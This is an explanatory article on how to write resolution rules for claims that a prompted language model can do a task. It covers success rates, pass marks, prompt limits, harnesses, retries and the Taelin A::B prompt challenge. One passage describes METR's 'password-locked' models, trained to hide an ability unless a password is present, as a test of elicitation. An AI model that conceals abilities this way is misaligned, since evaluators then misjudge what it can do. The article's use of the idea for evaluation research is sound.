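# How to settle claims that a language model can do something when prompted: trial rules, pass marks and the never-fails standard

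## What it means to say that a prompted model can do a task

A capability claim states that a given language model can do a given task, such as "This model can play tic-tac-toe." A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that takes a text input (the prompt) and returns more text. Researchers make capability claims in papers, companies in announcements, and private people in bets and on forecasting sites. A capability is prompt-elicited if a suitable prompt is enough to bring it out, without further training. Whether a capability claim is true depends on the rules about prompts, scoring and permitted failures, which the people making the claim often leave unstated.

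Tic-tac-toe shows why it can be hard to say whether a model can do a task. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, had language models play 100 games each against a program that never makes a mistake, moving first in half of them. Neither side can force a win, so a draw is the best possible result against this program. GPT-OSS 120B drew 80 games, failed to return a legal move in 8, and lost the other 12.

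Two honest testers can draw opposite conclusions from this record. The first takes "can play" to mean that the model knows the rules and usually holds its own, so 80 draws in 100 games against a perfect opponent are enough. The second expects anyone who has properly learned the game to stop losing, so 20 failures mean that the model cannot play. Neither has misread the results. A third tester might exclude the eight games with missing moves as technical faults and get 80 draws in 92 games, or 87%. A fourth might grade moves instead of games and find that the model chose an optimal move in 90.1% of the positions where a wrong move was available. The first two testers would probably agree about Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model that drew all 100 games, and they would agree about a model that lost every game, but they disagree about the models in between.

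### Why one prompt gives different answers

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each token, the model computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary. The software around it converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random, which is called sampling. A token with score z gets a probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is a setting called temperature. Lower temperatures favour high scores more strongly. Suppose the model has only two possible moves, the centre square with score 2 and an edge square with score 0. It plays the centre about 98% of the time at T = 0.5, 88% at T = 1 and 73% at T = 2. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one unlikely draw near the start can change the whole answer.

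A model's answers to the same question can vary even at temperature 0, where the software takes the highest-scoring token. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 graduate-level science questions, 100 times each at temperature 0. The questions have four options, so blind guessing would get about 25% right. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o beat that figure by about 22 percentage points when a question counted as passed if a majority of the 100 answers were right. When all 100 had to be right, the margin was 5 points, which chance could explain. These models are old and current ones would score higher, but the gap between the scores under the two standards closes only if a model gets nearly every question always right or always wrong.

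A single run is therefore weak evidence either way, so it is natural to ask for a success rate. An instance is one specific problem or game, and a trial is one attempt at it, scored by the rules. The success rate, p, is the long-run share of trials that succeed while the model, prompt, settings and source of instances stay fixed. Published evaluations increasingly use success rates. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, defines its headline figure as the probability that one sampled response solves the task, and estimates it from three attempts per task in its main results. *Riemann-Bench* (2026), a set of very hard mathematics problems, gives every model 100 independent attempts at each problem. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) argues that developers should emphasize this stable average rather than their best run.

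p depends on both which instance is drawn and which answer the model samples, and as an average it doesn't show how much each contributes. A model with p = 0.2 at multiplication may have a one-in-five chance of getting any given product right, or it may get a fifth of the products right every time and the others never. Repeated trials on the same instance distinguish these cases. They also show how consistent the model is. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) asked each multiple-choice question 10 times and called the model sure of its answer when at least 9 replies agreed, but a model can be sure in this sense and still be wrong.

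### The form of the claim and the five things to fix

With a success rate to refer to, the capability claim takes a definite logical form. There is some prompt, within stated limits, with which the model's success rate on a stated source of instances is at least a stated level. In symbols, for a model M at settings s,

∃ π ∈ Π such that p(M, s, π, D) ≥ θ

where Π is the set of permitted prompts, D the source of instances and θ the level.

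Because the claim begins with "there is", one prompt that works is enough to establish it, while a prompt that fails shows only that this prompt fails. Showing that the model *cannot* do the task is much harder, because that claim covers every prompt in Π. The definition also puts the prompt before the instances, so the same prompt has to serve for every instance that D supplies. If a tester could write a new prompt after seeing each instance, the prompt could contain the answer, and any model that can copy a number would count as able to multiply.

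A claim that the model "usually" succeeds might set θ at 0.6, and a claim of flawless play sets it at 1. Testers can't observe the long-run rate directly, so they count successes and need a pass mark, such as 45 successes in 50 trials, to reach a verdict.

Resolution criteria are the rules, written in advance, that decide whether a claim, bet or forecast question counts as true. To write them, somebody has to fix five things:

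1. The model and its settings: the exact version, the temperature, and how much reasoning the model may produce before it answers.
2. The prompt and any other help: who writes the prompt, how long it may be, and whether the model may use tools such as a calculator.
3. The instances: which problems or opponents, and how the tester draws them.
4. The scoring of a trial: whether a draw is a success, for example, and what happens after an illegal move.
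5. The pass mark: how many successes in how many trials.

The procedure for settling a claim follows this order because each choice depends on the ones before it. For example, a pass mark of 45 in 50 supports a much weaker claim if the opponent moves at random than if it plays perfectly.

Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, arrive at a similar list from the engineering side. They model a benchmark score as the joint result of the samples, the prompt, the decoding method (how the software draws tokens), the scoring rule and the model, plus noise. They include no pass mark, because one isn't needed to calculate a score. Rada and Lisý likewise fixed the model settings, the text format, the opponent and the scoring, and set no pass mark. They were measuring performance, and people need to decide what a result is good enough for only when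 they want a yes-or-no answer.

### Trying, competence and performance

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, think it is too generous to count every success regardless of its source, as the account so far does. Their paper extends to language models a long philosophical debate about what "can" means when said of people. They start from what they take to be the working view among practitioners, that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions (prompt, sampling method and so on). The logical form above is a version of this view. They object that reliable success can be a coincidence. They imagine a man called Kevin who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without error because he has seen these vases before and memorised the labels. He succeeds reliably but may have no ability to detect forgeries. The same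 applies to a model whose training data included the test answers.

Harding and Sharadin's own analysis adds a condition. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". In the full version, there must be some set of conditions in which, reliably across instances, the model's output succeeds if aiming at the task is the best explanation of that output. Trying in this sense requires no will or intention, and their test for it looks only at behaviour. An output counts as an attempt at the task if it changes when the input changes in ways that matter to the task, and stays the same when the input changes in ways that do not.

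Suppose a model answers 57 to 23 + 34. If it is attempting addition, its answer should change when 23 is replaced with 24 and stay the same when the question is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". If the prompt begins with an instruction to output 57 whatever the question, the model still answers 23 + 34 correctly, but it also answers 57 to 24 + 34, so its output was not an attempt at addition.

A tester who follows this analysis discards the outputs that are not attempts and measures how reliably the model succeeds on the rest. Developers train many models to decline harmful requests, and Harding and Sharadin hold that such training mostly changes how often the model tries, not how well it does when it tries. On this view, a refusal is not an attempt, so it does not count against the capability. Excluding refusals seems right for assessing a danger, but it is wrong for settling a bet that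 the model will finish the job, so whoever writes the scoring rule should specify whether refusals count as failures.

The analysis has weaknesses, several of which Harding and Sharadin raise themselves. If training were so thorough that no prompt ever got the model to try a task, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say it had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest requiring that the model have some action practically available to it that would lead to success. The behavioural test also does not work for tasks like translation, where almost any change to the input matters. If a model tries on only a narrow range of instances, success on those is weak evidence that it can do the task as a whole. The analysis also gives no number for "reliably". The threshold depends on the capability, and for hate speech one instance may be enough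 to cause concern.

The talk of trying rests on an older distinction, from linguistics and developmental psychology, between competence (what a system knows) and performance (what it does when called on). Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that such comparisons have neglected this distinction. Performance constraints are limits that keep a system from showing what it knows. For example, infants drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But when a puppet show includes an object that floats unsupported, they stare at it for longer, as if surprised, so poor motor control had hidden their knowledge.

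Removing a constraint can also strengthen the case that a competence is missing. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, which makes it safer to conclude that he lacked the competence.

Something similar happens with language models. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, which takes up Firestone's distinction, cites work by Hu and Frank showing that the auxiliary demands of a task can mask what a model is able to do. Li and colleagues report that after a round of further training, their model's score on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, fell by 47% in relative terms, to 25.14. The model was often giving the right answer but then continuing to write, because a fault in the training had removed the signal for when to stop. Fixing that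 fault raised the score to 66.44, higher than before the further training. Someone who saw only the low score would have concluded that the model had lost its ability to reason.

It is sometimes hard to tell whether a failure shows that a model lacks an ability or that the test demanded something extra. Rada and Lisý also had models play a disguised tic-tac-toe, in which players take turns claiming numbers from 6 to 14 and the first to hold three that sum to 30 wins. The possible lines of play are exactly those of the ordinary game. GPT-OSS fell from 90.1% optimal moves in the ordinary game to 77.9% in the disguised one, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model, rose from 95.6% to 99.1%. If the disguise is irrelevant to the task, GPT-OSS seems less able to play tic-tac-toe than its ordinary results suggest. But the disguise adds arithmetic, which may have caused the drop, and the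 data do not show which explanation is correct.

One reason not to bet on a model's competence is that the losing side can always name another constraint that kept the model's performance below that competence. A bet on performance under the best permitted conditions avoids this problem, provided that someone has written down what is permitted.

### Two thresholds, and a model that succeeds one time in five

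Two papers from 2026 put the bar for a capability into mathematical terms, and put it in different places.

Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who study how to transfer capabilities from one model to another, call a capability present when the model's average score stays significantly above a baseline and holds up under small rewordings. The average covers a range of both questions and prompts. This differs from requiring only that some prompt works, because one very good prompt among many poor ones barely raises the average. They distinguish latent capabilities, which prompting or direct adjustment of the model's internal activity can bring out, from absent ones, which need training.

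A model's average score over many questions can stay nearly the same when a prompt is reworded, even if its success rate on individual questions changes a lot. Meincke and colleagues compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". With the polite wording, GPT-4o's success rate was 61 percentage points higher on one question and 63 points lower on another. Over all 198 questions, the average difference was close to zero.

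*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines capability problem by problem. A problem is feasible for a model if the probability of a correct solution is at least 0.125, null if it is below about 0.023, and transitional in between. The upper figure is 1/8, the rate at which eight attempts produce one correct solution on average. The lower comes from a rule of thumb that after 128 failures in a row, the true rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3/128. The paper describes the upper bound as marking reliable solvability, but at exactly 0.125, eight attempts produce no correct answer about 34% of the time. The bound suits a user who can take many attempts and pick out a good one (pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds), but not a user who needs every attempt to work (pass^k).

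Feasibility also doesn't carry over from the parts of a task to the whole. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that gets each of five steps right with probability 0.3. Every step clears the bound, but the chance of getting all five right is 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024, which is well within the null range.

Whether a model that succeeds in 20% of its trials can do the task depends on the definition of "can" and on where the 20% comes from. A real example is Qwen1.5-7B, a small model that Balasubramanian and colleagues raised from 8.0% to 20.1% on a set of competition mathematics problems by adjusting its internal activity. They count this as amplifying a latent capability.

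| Where the 20% comes from | Harding and Sharadin | Balasubramanian and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-digit multiplication, any product right one time in five | Probably not: it tries and mostly fails | Yes, if the rate holds across wordings, since guessing earns almost nothing | Yes, on every product |
| A fifth of the products always right, the rest never | Not for the whole task | Yes, on the same average | Yes on a fifth of the products, null on the rest |
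| The model declines four times in five and is right whenever it answers | Yes, if the attempts cover the whole range | Yes, if the rate holds across wordings | Yes |
| 20% with one special wording, almost never with others | Probably not | No; latent at most | Yes, with that wording |
| Four-option questions, each right one time in five | Probably not | No: guessing earns 25% | Yes |

The last row shows a limit of the fixed lower bound. Someone who guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, and so would count as capable of answering every question in the set. This matters little in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, because the model has to produce the exact result of a calculation in an invented algebraic system, but the 0.125 bound should not be used for multiple-choice tests.

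Each definition suits the work it was written for, but none was meant to settle a bet. Resolution criteria work better if they state the pass level θ instead of using the word "capability". The multiplying model passes at θ = 0.1 and fails at θ = 0.9, and anyone who disagrees with this meaning of "can" can at least object to a specific number before the trials begin.

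## Who may write the prompt, what help is allowed, and what a failed search shows

What a pass means depends largely on which prompts are permitted (the set Π in the logical form of the claim). If the tester permits only a plain statement of the task, a pass shows that the model can do the task for an ordinary user. A pass when anyone may submit any prompt shows that somebody could get the model to do it, perhaps after days of work. The claim also changes if the model is given other help, such as room for written working, a calculator, a second attempt, or software that keeps notes for it. A prize challenge from April 2024 involved nearly all of these choices, and the people who followed it argued about several of them.

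### The A::B challenge

The challenge came from a Twitter post by the programmer Victor Taelin about "A simple puzzle GPTs will NEVER solve". GPT stands for generative pre-trained transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and most other large language models. Taelin thought the design itself prevented GPTs from solving the puzzle, so he expected larger ones to fail too.

The puzzle uses four symbols: A#, #A, B# and #B. An instance is a row of these symbols, and the solver rewrites neighbouring pairs whose # signs face each other. Facing symbols with the same letter cancel out, and facing symbols with different letters swap places:

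- A# #A becomes nothing
- B# #B becomes nothing
- A# #B becomes #B A#
- B# #A becomes #A B#

Taelin, in *GPTs dumb*, works through the five-symbol row B# A# #B #A B#:

1. A# and #B swap, which leaves B# #B A# #A B#.
2. B# and #B cancel, which leaves A# #A B#.
3. A# and #A cancel, which leaves B#.

No # signs face each other any more, so the answer is B#. Each step is easy, but the model has to copy the rest of the row correctly every time, and one mistake can make the answer wrong. A row of 12 symbols can take 36 steps, although Taelin put the average at 6.

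Taelin, in *A::B Prompting Challenge*, offered $10,000 for a prompt that solved random 12-symbol instances at least 90% of the time. He set these conditions:

- The prompt could be up to 8K (about 8,000) tokens of text long and could contain anything, including papers, code and worked examples.
- The model could use up to 32K tokens to work on the problem, in a single reply that ended with the solution.
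- Entrants could choose any public GPT-type model released before the challenge, but could not train it further, connect it to the internet or let it run code.
- A prompt won if it solved 45 of 50 instances on Taelin's evaluator, a program that he promised to publish after the deadline.

Each entrant first posted a hash of their prompt instead of the prompt itself, so that rivals could not copy it. A hash is a short code that a standard function (here Keccak256) computes from a text. Nobody can practically recover the text from the hash, or write a different text with the same hash. Once an entrant revealed the prompt, anyone could recompute the hash and confirm that the entrant had finished the prompt in time. The earliest hash that belonged to a valid prompt would win. Even a small change to the text changes the hash, and one entrant's prompt did not match its hash, apparently because of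 blank lines at the start or end.

Some readers accused Taelin of changing the challenge, because they had taken the seven-symbol example in his original post to be the challenge itself. Taelin replied that the example was only an illustration, apologised, and conceded that his original statement was wrong because GPTs could obviously solve seven-symbol instances. He said he had picked 12 symbols to give entrants a real chance, and he still expected no GPT to manage 20 without running code. He had originally written "NEVER" without specifying a length, so a reader could take the claim to cover only the example, rows of moderate length, or rows of any length.

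The newsletter report *Anime pfp anon eclipses $10k A::B prompting challenge* says the best models' success rate rose from 10% to over 90% within 48 hours. Taelin declared the challenge beaten and named the winner, a pseudonymous user called Bob. Taelin had said beforehand that a win would not show that GPTs can solve the puzzle in general. That caveat is fair, since the rules tested nothing longer than 12 symbols, but the win did refute the claim he had put money on.

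A second prize of $2,500 went to the cheapest prompt that worked. Entrants ran the published evaluator themselves on 12 instances and needed 10 correct. That pass mark, 83%, was lower than before, and 12 trials separate good prompts from bad much less reliably than 50 do. The winner's run used Anthropic's Claude 3 and cost $2.76. Another entrant got 11 of 12 with GPT-4 for $1.85, and had posted the hash in time but published the evaluator run only after the deadline. The winner argued that the run came too late. The rule, as the other entrant quoted it, covered all prompts "submitted by Wednesday", which seems to favour that entrant, who nevertheless congratulated the winner and let the matter drop. Separate deadlines for committing to a prompt, revealing it and running it would have avoided the disagreement.

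### A plain prompt or the best one anyone can find

The same puzzle is a much harder test when nobody may improve the prompt. *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently* is a question on Manifold, a site where users bet play money on future events. Its creator required the exact text of Taelin's original post, with only the instance changed, and rows of at least 20 symbols. One trader found the winning prompt from Taelin's challenge comically long and doubted that GPT-5 would be enough of an improvement to manage with the plain text. To pass, GPT-5 would have to work out a reliable method from a description and one example, whereas the models in Taelin's challenge only had to carry out a method that a person had already worked out and tested on them.

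Carrying out a known method is still an ability. If a prompt contains the full algorithm, the test becomes one of accurate execution over many steps, which is what Taelin doubted that GPTs could do. Worked examples also help, by showing the model a layout in which it makes fewer copying errors. The help goes too far when the prompt contains the answers. Taelin noted that seven symbols give only about 16,000 instances (4⁷ = 16,384) and claimed that a prompt could hold all their solutions. A prompt within his own 8K limit could not, even at one token per solution, but a longer one might. With 12 symbols there are about 16.8 million instances, so no entrant could have used an answer table. Whoever sets a length limit should compare it with the number of possible instances.

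A tight limit can also keep the method out of the prompt. Manifold's *Can LLM generate a Lonpos puzzle solution before the end of 2025?* (2025) is about a puzzle in which the player fits pieces made of joined beads into a pyramid. The creator allowed fewer than 300 words and compared the prompt to explaining the game to a child, with a brief description and a picture. Describing every piece or giving step-by-step coding instructions would disqualify the prompt even within 300 words, because the test is whether the model can find the constraints itself.

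*GPT-4 Multiplication Competition* (2023), on the forum LessWrong, scored prompts by their length instead of setting a length limit. The goal was to find the shortest prompt that gets GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to multiply six-digit integers with over 75% accuracy. GPT-4 could explain multiplication algorithms and write correct code for them, but it did not use them reliably when asked for a product. The length of the shortest working prompt would therefore measure how much prompting it takes to get the model to apply algorithms it can already explain, which a yes-or-no verdict at a fixed length would not show.

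The competition had no stated number of trials, however, so nobody could say whether a prompt had reached 75%. People replied that a prompt seemed to get an example right, or that a shortened version had failed. One participant could never get the original prompt to work in Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, but offered another, about half as long, that worked "most of the time" there. The difference in results may come from the prompts or from differences between Bing Chat and GPT-4 itself.

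If the person writing the prompt knows the subject well, a sceptic can ask how much of the work that person did. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that in 2026 Kevin Barreto and Liam Price were the first to obtain a solution to one of Epoch's collection of unsolved mathematical problems, using GPT-5.4 Pro. A reader objected in a comment beneath the post that the breakthrough consisted of people finding the right sequence of prompts. But the post had already reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 could also solve the problem at least some of the time in Epoch's own testing software. Repeating a success with someone else's prompt and software answers the objection better than arguing about the original transcript.

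### Working space, code and repeated attempts

A model that writes out intermediate steps can build on them, as a person does on paper. A test that allows only the final answer is closer to mental arithmetic. When a reader of the multiplication competition objected that GPT-4 has no internal algorithm for multiplying, the competition's author replied that people don't have one either but can still multiply accurately on a scratchpad.

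Output limits can decide the result. In the contest for Taelin's second prize, one entrant's prompt got 8 of 12 instances right. One of the four misses was a wrong answer. In the other three, the model reached its limit of 4,096 output tokens before it finished. Taelin had warned entrants about output limits and counted a reply without an answer as a miss, so the prompt fell short of 10. With a higher limit, it might have scored as high as 11. The score correctly reflects how that prompt performed with that model and limit, but it would be poor evidence that the model can't do the puzzle.

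Letting the model run code changes the claim further, because a few lines of Python solve any A::B instance and the model only has to write them. Taelin banned this, but one entrant, unaware of the ban, tested a prompt in the ChatGPT app, where GPT-4 could call a built-in code interpreter. Another participant noticed that the interpreter had run something and pointed out the ban. The entrant then asked whether the prompt could include code, since Taelin had allowed "ANYTHING" in it. A third participant thought it could, provided that nothing executed the code. On this reading, the model may work through a program in the prompt line by line, making its own mistakes, but no computer may run it.

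A ban on code has to cover the software that comes with the model as well as the wording of the prompt. In the Lonpos question, the prompt may not explicitly ask the model to write a brute-force search program, but the stated criteria don't cover a model that writes one unasked. The GPT-5 question was stricter, because its creator would cancel it if GPT-5 came with a code interpreter that users could not turn off.

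The main dispute over Manifold's question *Will GPT4/Opus report >50% score on ARC in 2024?* was about repeated attempts. ARC is a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples and applying it to a new grid. The question would resolve YES if someone publicly showed GPT-4 or Claude Opus solving at least half the puzzles. Ryan Greenblatt then reported 50% on the public test set using a script that called GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. The script had the model write roughly 8,000 small Python programs per puzzle and chose among them by checking which reproduced the examples.

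One trader would have accepted detailed instructions, text versions of the grids and several attempts with feedback, but not a script that manages thousands of attempts. In that case, he or she said, the script, not the model, had solved ARC. Another trader answered that neither could have done it alone. The question's creator had earlier indicated that the approach would count, and some people had traded on that. He was now waiting for ARC's public leaderboard, which accepted such hybrids, but the top score there was only 42%. A trader said the unaided model scored 9% on the same leaderboard. People proposed resolving the question as YES, making a partial payout or cancelling it, among other options.

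The traders cared about retries because many attempts can make an unlikely success almost certain. Suppose that each program has only one chance in 1,000 of being right. Among 8,000 independent programs, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁰⁰, or 99.97%. The script can use the examples in the puzzle to pick a promising program without seeing the answer. A pass under these rules shows that the model occasionally produces a correct program and that a check that takes little computation can find it. That is a real result, but we can infer little from it about what a user gets from a single request. Taelin excluded this kind of search by specifying a "single inference call".

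### The harness and the model version

A harness is the software that gives a model its task and tools and manages its memory. On tasks with many turns, the choice of harness can matter more than any setting of the model. The clearest current example is GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, which received two very different scores on the same benchmark on the same day in September 2026.

The benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions. A model has to find out the controls and the goal by playing, and its score reflects how few actions it needs compared with people. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisation behind the benchmark reports results from two harnesses. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction,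 which condenses a conversation when it grows too long. The headline scores are 62.7% and 99.9%, but they come from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 36 points higher in the adapter than in the Standard harness when both runs used maximum reasoning effort, and 45 points higher when both used high effort. Even with no reasoning effort, it scored far better in the adapter than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The headline run cost about $19,000 in the adapter, compared with $26,000 in the Standard harness. A bet that Astra scores at least 80% on ARC-AGI-3 needs to name the harness, because it would win in the adapter and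 lose in the Standard harness.

OpenAI had argued for the more generous arrangement before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out each game again at every move, using only a record of its past moves and some brief notes. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but it compared the same model on the same games, and ARC Prize's results for Astra support the same conclusion.

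ARC Prize now reports both figures because they support different claims. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface, so its figure suits a bet on which model is better. The adapter lets a model use the memory features its developer built for it, so its figure suits a bet on what the product can do. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where the model could execute code. Astra wrote its own maze solver and other tools for particular games, and ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

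Comparing two models is unsound if their scores come from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a large improvement, but a good part of the apparent jump came from the change of harness.

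The rules should also specify the model's version. Taelin recommended exact releases such as gpt-4-0314, whose name includes its release date, 14 March. A company can change the model behind a name like "GPT-4" or "ChatGPT" without changing the name. A claim about "any GPT" also becomes easier to satisfy with each release, so Taelin admitted only models already public when he announced the challenge. A bet about what will become possible can instead admit every model released before the deadline, but its rules should then state whether the model must still be available when someone checks the result.

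### Picking the winner from many prompts

Searching for a good prompt is worthwhile because wording and layout can change results a great deal. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) showed that GPT-3, OpenAI's main model of 2020, sometimes did better with no worked examples than with several, including when translating from French. The essayist Gwern, who wrote an early guide to prompting GPT-3, suggests that the model mistook the ten translation examples for a story to continue. Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that formatting alone, such as separators and spacing, could change one open model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

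Later results are more mixed. Meincke and colleagues compared polite and commanding wordings and found that they hardly differed on average, although each did far better than the other on certain questions. A new wording can therefore look excellent on a dozen instances merely because it happens to help on those instances.

Chance can produce the same illusion without any real effect of wording. Take a prompt whose true success rate is 70%, well short of a 90% standard. The probability that it gets at least 10 of 12 instances right is

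66 × 0.7¹⁰ × 0.3² + 12 × 0.7¹¹ × 0.3 + 0.7¹² ≈ 0.168 + 0.071 + 0.014 ≈ 0.25.

A prompt that succeeds 70% of the time will pass, by scoring 10, 11 or 12 out of 12, in about one test in four. If 20 people each submit a prompt of this quality and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or about 99.7%, and on average five pass. The best of the 20 will score 11 or 12 about 83% of the time, which looks like a success rate above 90%, although every prompt's true rate is 70%.

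The same thing happens when one person runs one prompt many times and reports the best run. Taelin's second prize relied on runs that entrants did themselves, and someone in the thread asked an entrant, "Did you run it just once?" A shortest-prompt competition is especially prone to this, because each word a participant cuts makes a new prompt, and the shortest one to pass may have passed by luck.

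The remedy is to retest the winning prompt on instances that weren't used to choose it. A prompt that succeeds 70% of the time and got at least 10 of 12 by luck has only a 25% chance of doing so again, and only about one chance in 1,400 of getting at least 45 of 50. The organiser should fix the number of new instances beforehand and leave the original score out of the final one. If the winner fails, the organiser can test the runner-up, but each further candidate is another chance for a weak prompt to pass by luck, so the rules should limit the number of candidates.

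In 2020, a user called Nick tried to correct GPT-3's tendency to answer nonsense questions as if they made sense. He added an introduction to the prompt, telling the model to answer normal questions and reply "yo be real" to nonsense, and it worked on the examples he showed. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* reports that Nick had not tried many prompts and thought he might have been lucky. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, later retested the approach with three more examples in the prompt and the option of answering "I don't know", and published every question he had tried. GPT-3 sometimes replied "yo be real" to meaningful questions and "I don't know" to many easy ones. Davis also tried some of the questions with the exact prompt used by a user called "rictic", which did not suggest "I don't know" as an answer. GPT-3 rejected the same meaningful questions and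 gave wrong answers where it had previously replied "I don't know". These prompts changed GPT-3's behaviour but did not make it good at telling sense from nonsense.

METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, includes the same precaution in its guidelines for elicitation, which means getting a model to show its best performance. Evaluators improve their prompts and software on a development set of tasks and take the final score from a separate test set. METR treats a much better score on the development set as a sign that the evaluators have fitted their methods to those tasks.

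### What a failed search shows

A prompt that passes a fresh test proves the claim that some permitted prompt works, but a prompt that fails proves much less. Gwern (2020) told GPT-3 users, "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." In his experience, most apparent failures of GPT-3 went away when he found a better prompt or better settings. He compares this to an IQ test, where a child can hardly get a top score by accident but can easily get a low one from being bored or afraid of the examiner.

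The first half of Gwern's statement holds only if the success wasn't a lucky guess and the prompt didn't contain the answer. The second half is logically correct, but taken alone it would make a capability claim impossible to refute, because whoever makes the claim could answer every failure by saying that the right prompt hasn't been found yet. A failed search is still evidence, and its weight depends on how likely the search was to succeed if a working prompt exists.

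Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a working prompt exists. A casual search might have a 30% chance of finding one if it exists. If that search fails, the probability that one exists falls only to 0.35/0.85, or about 41%. If a thorough search with a 90% chance fails instead, the probability falls to 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. In the A::B challenge, an observer who stopped when the best models were solving 10% of the instances would have concluded that they could not do the puzzle, but two days of work by many people with $10,000 at stake showed that they could.

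METR's guidelines are meant to make a search thorough enough that its failure is evidence the model lacks the ability. They divide failures by how easily someone could fix them. "Spurious" failures, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions, a refusal on ethical grounds, or a simple formatting error, have simple fixes that work across nearly all tasks. Evaluators may fix these even during the final test, or count the run as a success. "Real" failures, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult technical idea, have no obvious fix. Evaluators try to reduce these on the development set but don't correct them in the final test. Some failures fall in between because a fix for one task could make the model do worse on another. For example, a model may run out of tokens because it checks every step, but it might need the same caution on other tasks.

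Under the guidelines, evaluators may stop only after they have dealt with every spurious failure they found on the development set, and with either all the major types of failure or, if new types keep appearing, the five most important. They then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR suggests checking this declaration later by having another team try to beat the score. It also suggests testing the search on a "password-locked" model, which is trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Because the testers know the ability is there, they can see how often their search recovers it, which gives some idea of whether 30% or 90% is the better estimate in the calculation above. The estimate remains rough, because an ability hidden on purpose may be easier or harder to bring out than one that nobody has yet found. METR describes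 its recommendations as informed guesses that it had not confirmed by experiment.

These rules favor the model because METR wants to know what a determined user could get it to do. They would be a poor fit for most bets. The three cut-off replies that counted against an entrant in Taelin's contest might qualify as spurious failures, and METR's procedure would then allow a rerun with more output space. Taelin had told entrants to choose a model with enough output space, so he had good reason to count the replies as misses. A bet can follow either policy, as long as the parties write the rule down before anyone sees the results.

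### Deadlines and the burden of proof

Nobody can try every possible prompt, so a bet needs a deadline and a default verdict. The Lonpos question resolves NO if nobody has publicly posted a qualifying prompt by the end of 2025, and the prompt must work for anyone who tries it. This puts the burden of proof on the people who bet YES, which is sensible because they need only one prompt, while the people who bet NO would have to rule out every possible prompt. But NO means only that nobody posted a qualifying prompt in time. If few people looked, it is weak evidence about the model, and a qualifying prompt posted the following January would not make the verdict wrong.

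A claim that models will never do something is harder to establish, because no number of failures can prove it. Taelin dealt with this by offering a prize, which gave other people a reason to search for a working prompt. An unclaimed prize would have supported his claim more strongly than his own failed prompts did, and the support would have grown with the size of the prize, the number of entrants and the time they had. He also limited prompts to 8K tokens and models to those already public, which replaced a claim about all future GPTs with one that a week of testing could refute.

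If the capability is dangerous, there is good reason to place the burden of proof on whoever says the model lacks it. Wrongly concluding that a model can't break into computer networks could do far more harm than taking precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical", the top level for cybersecurity risk in its safety framework. Under this burden of proof, that uncertainty is enough to justify stricter safeguards, even though it doesn't show that Astra had the capability.

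A developer may also say it "cannot rule out" a danger when its tests have established very little. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, argues that evaluations need to be demanding enough to rule serious risks in as well as out. A model that fails an easy test probably lacks the dangerous skill, but a model that passes may still be far from causing real harm. Once models begin to pass the easy tests, developers can neither rule the danger out nor show that it exists from those results. Thirty failed attempts to make a model complete a network attack could therefore settle a bet as NO at its deadline and still leave the developer unable to declare the model safe.

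## What counts as a success in one trial: wins, draws, illegal moves and cheating

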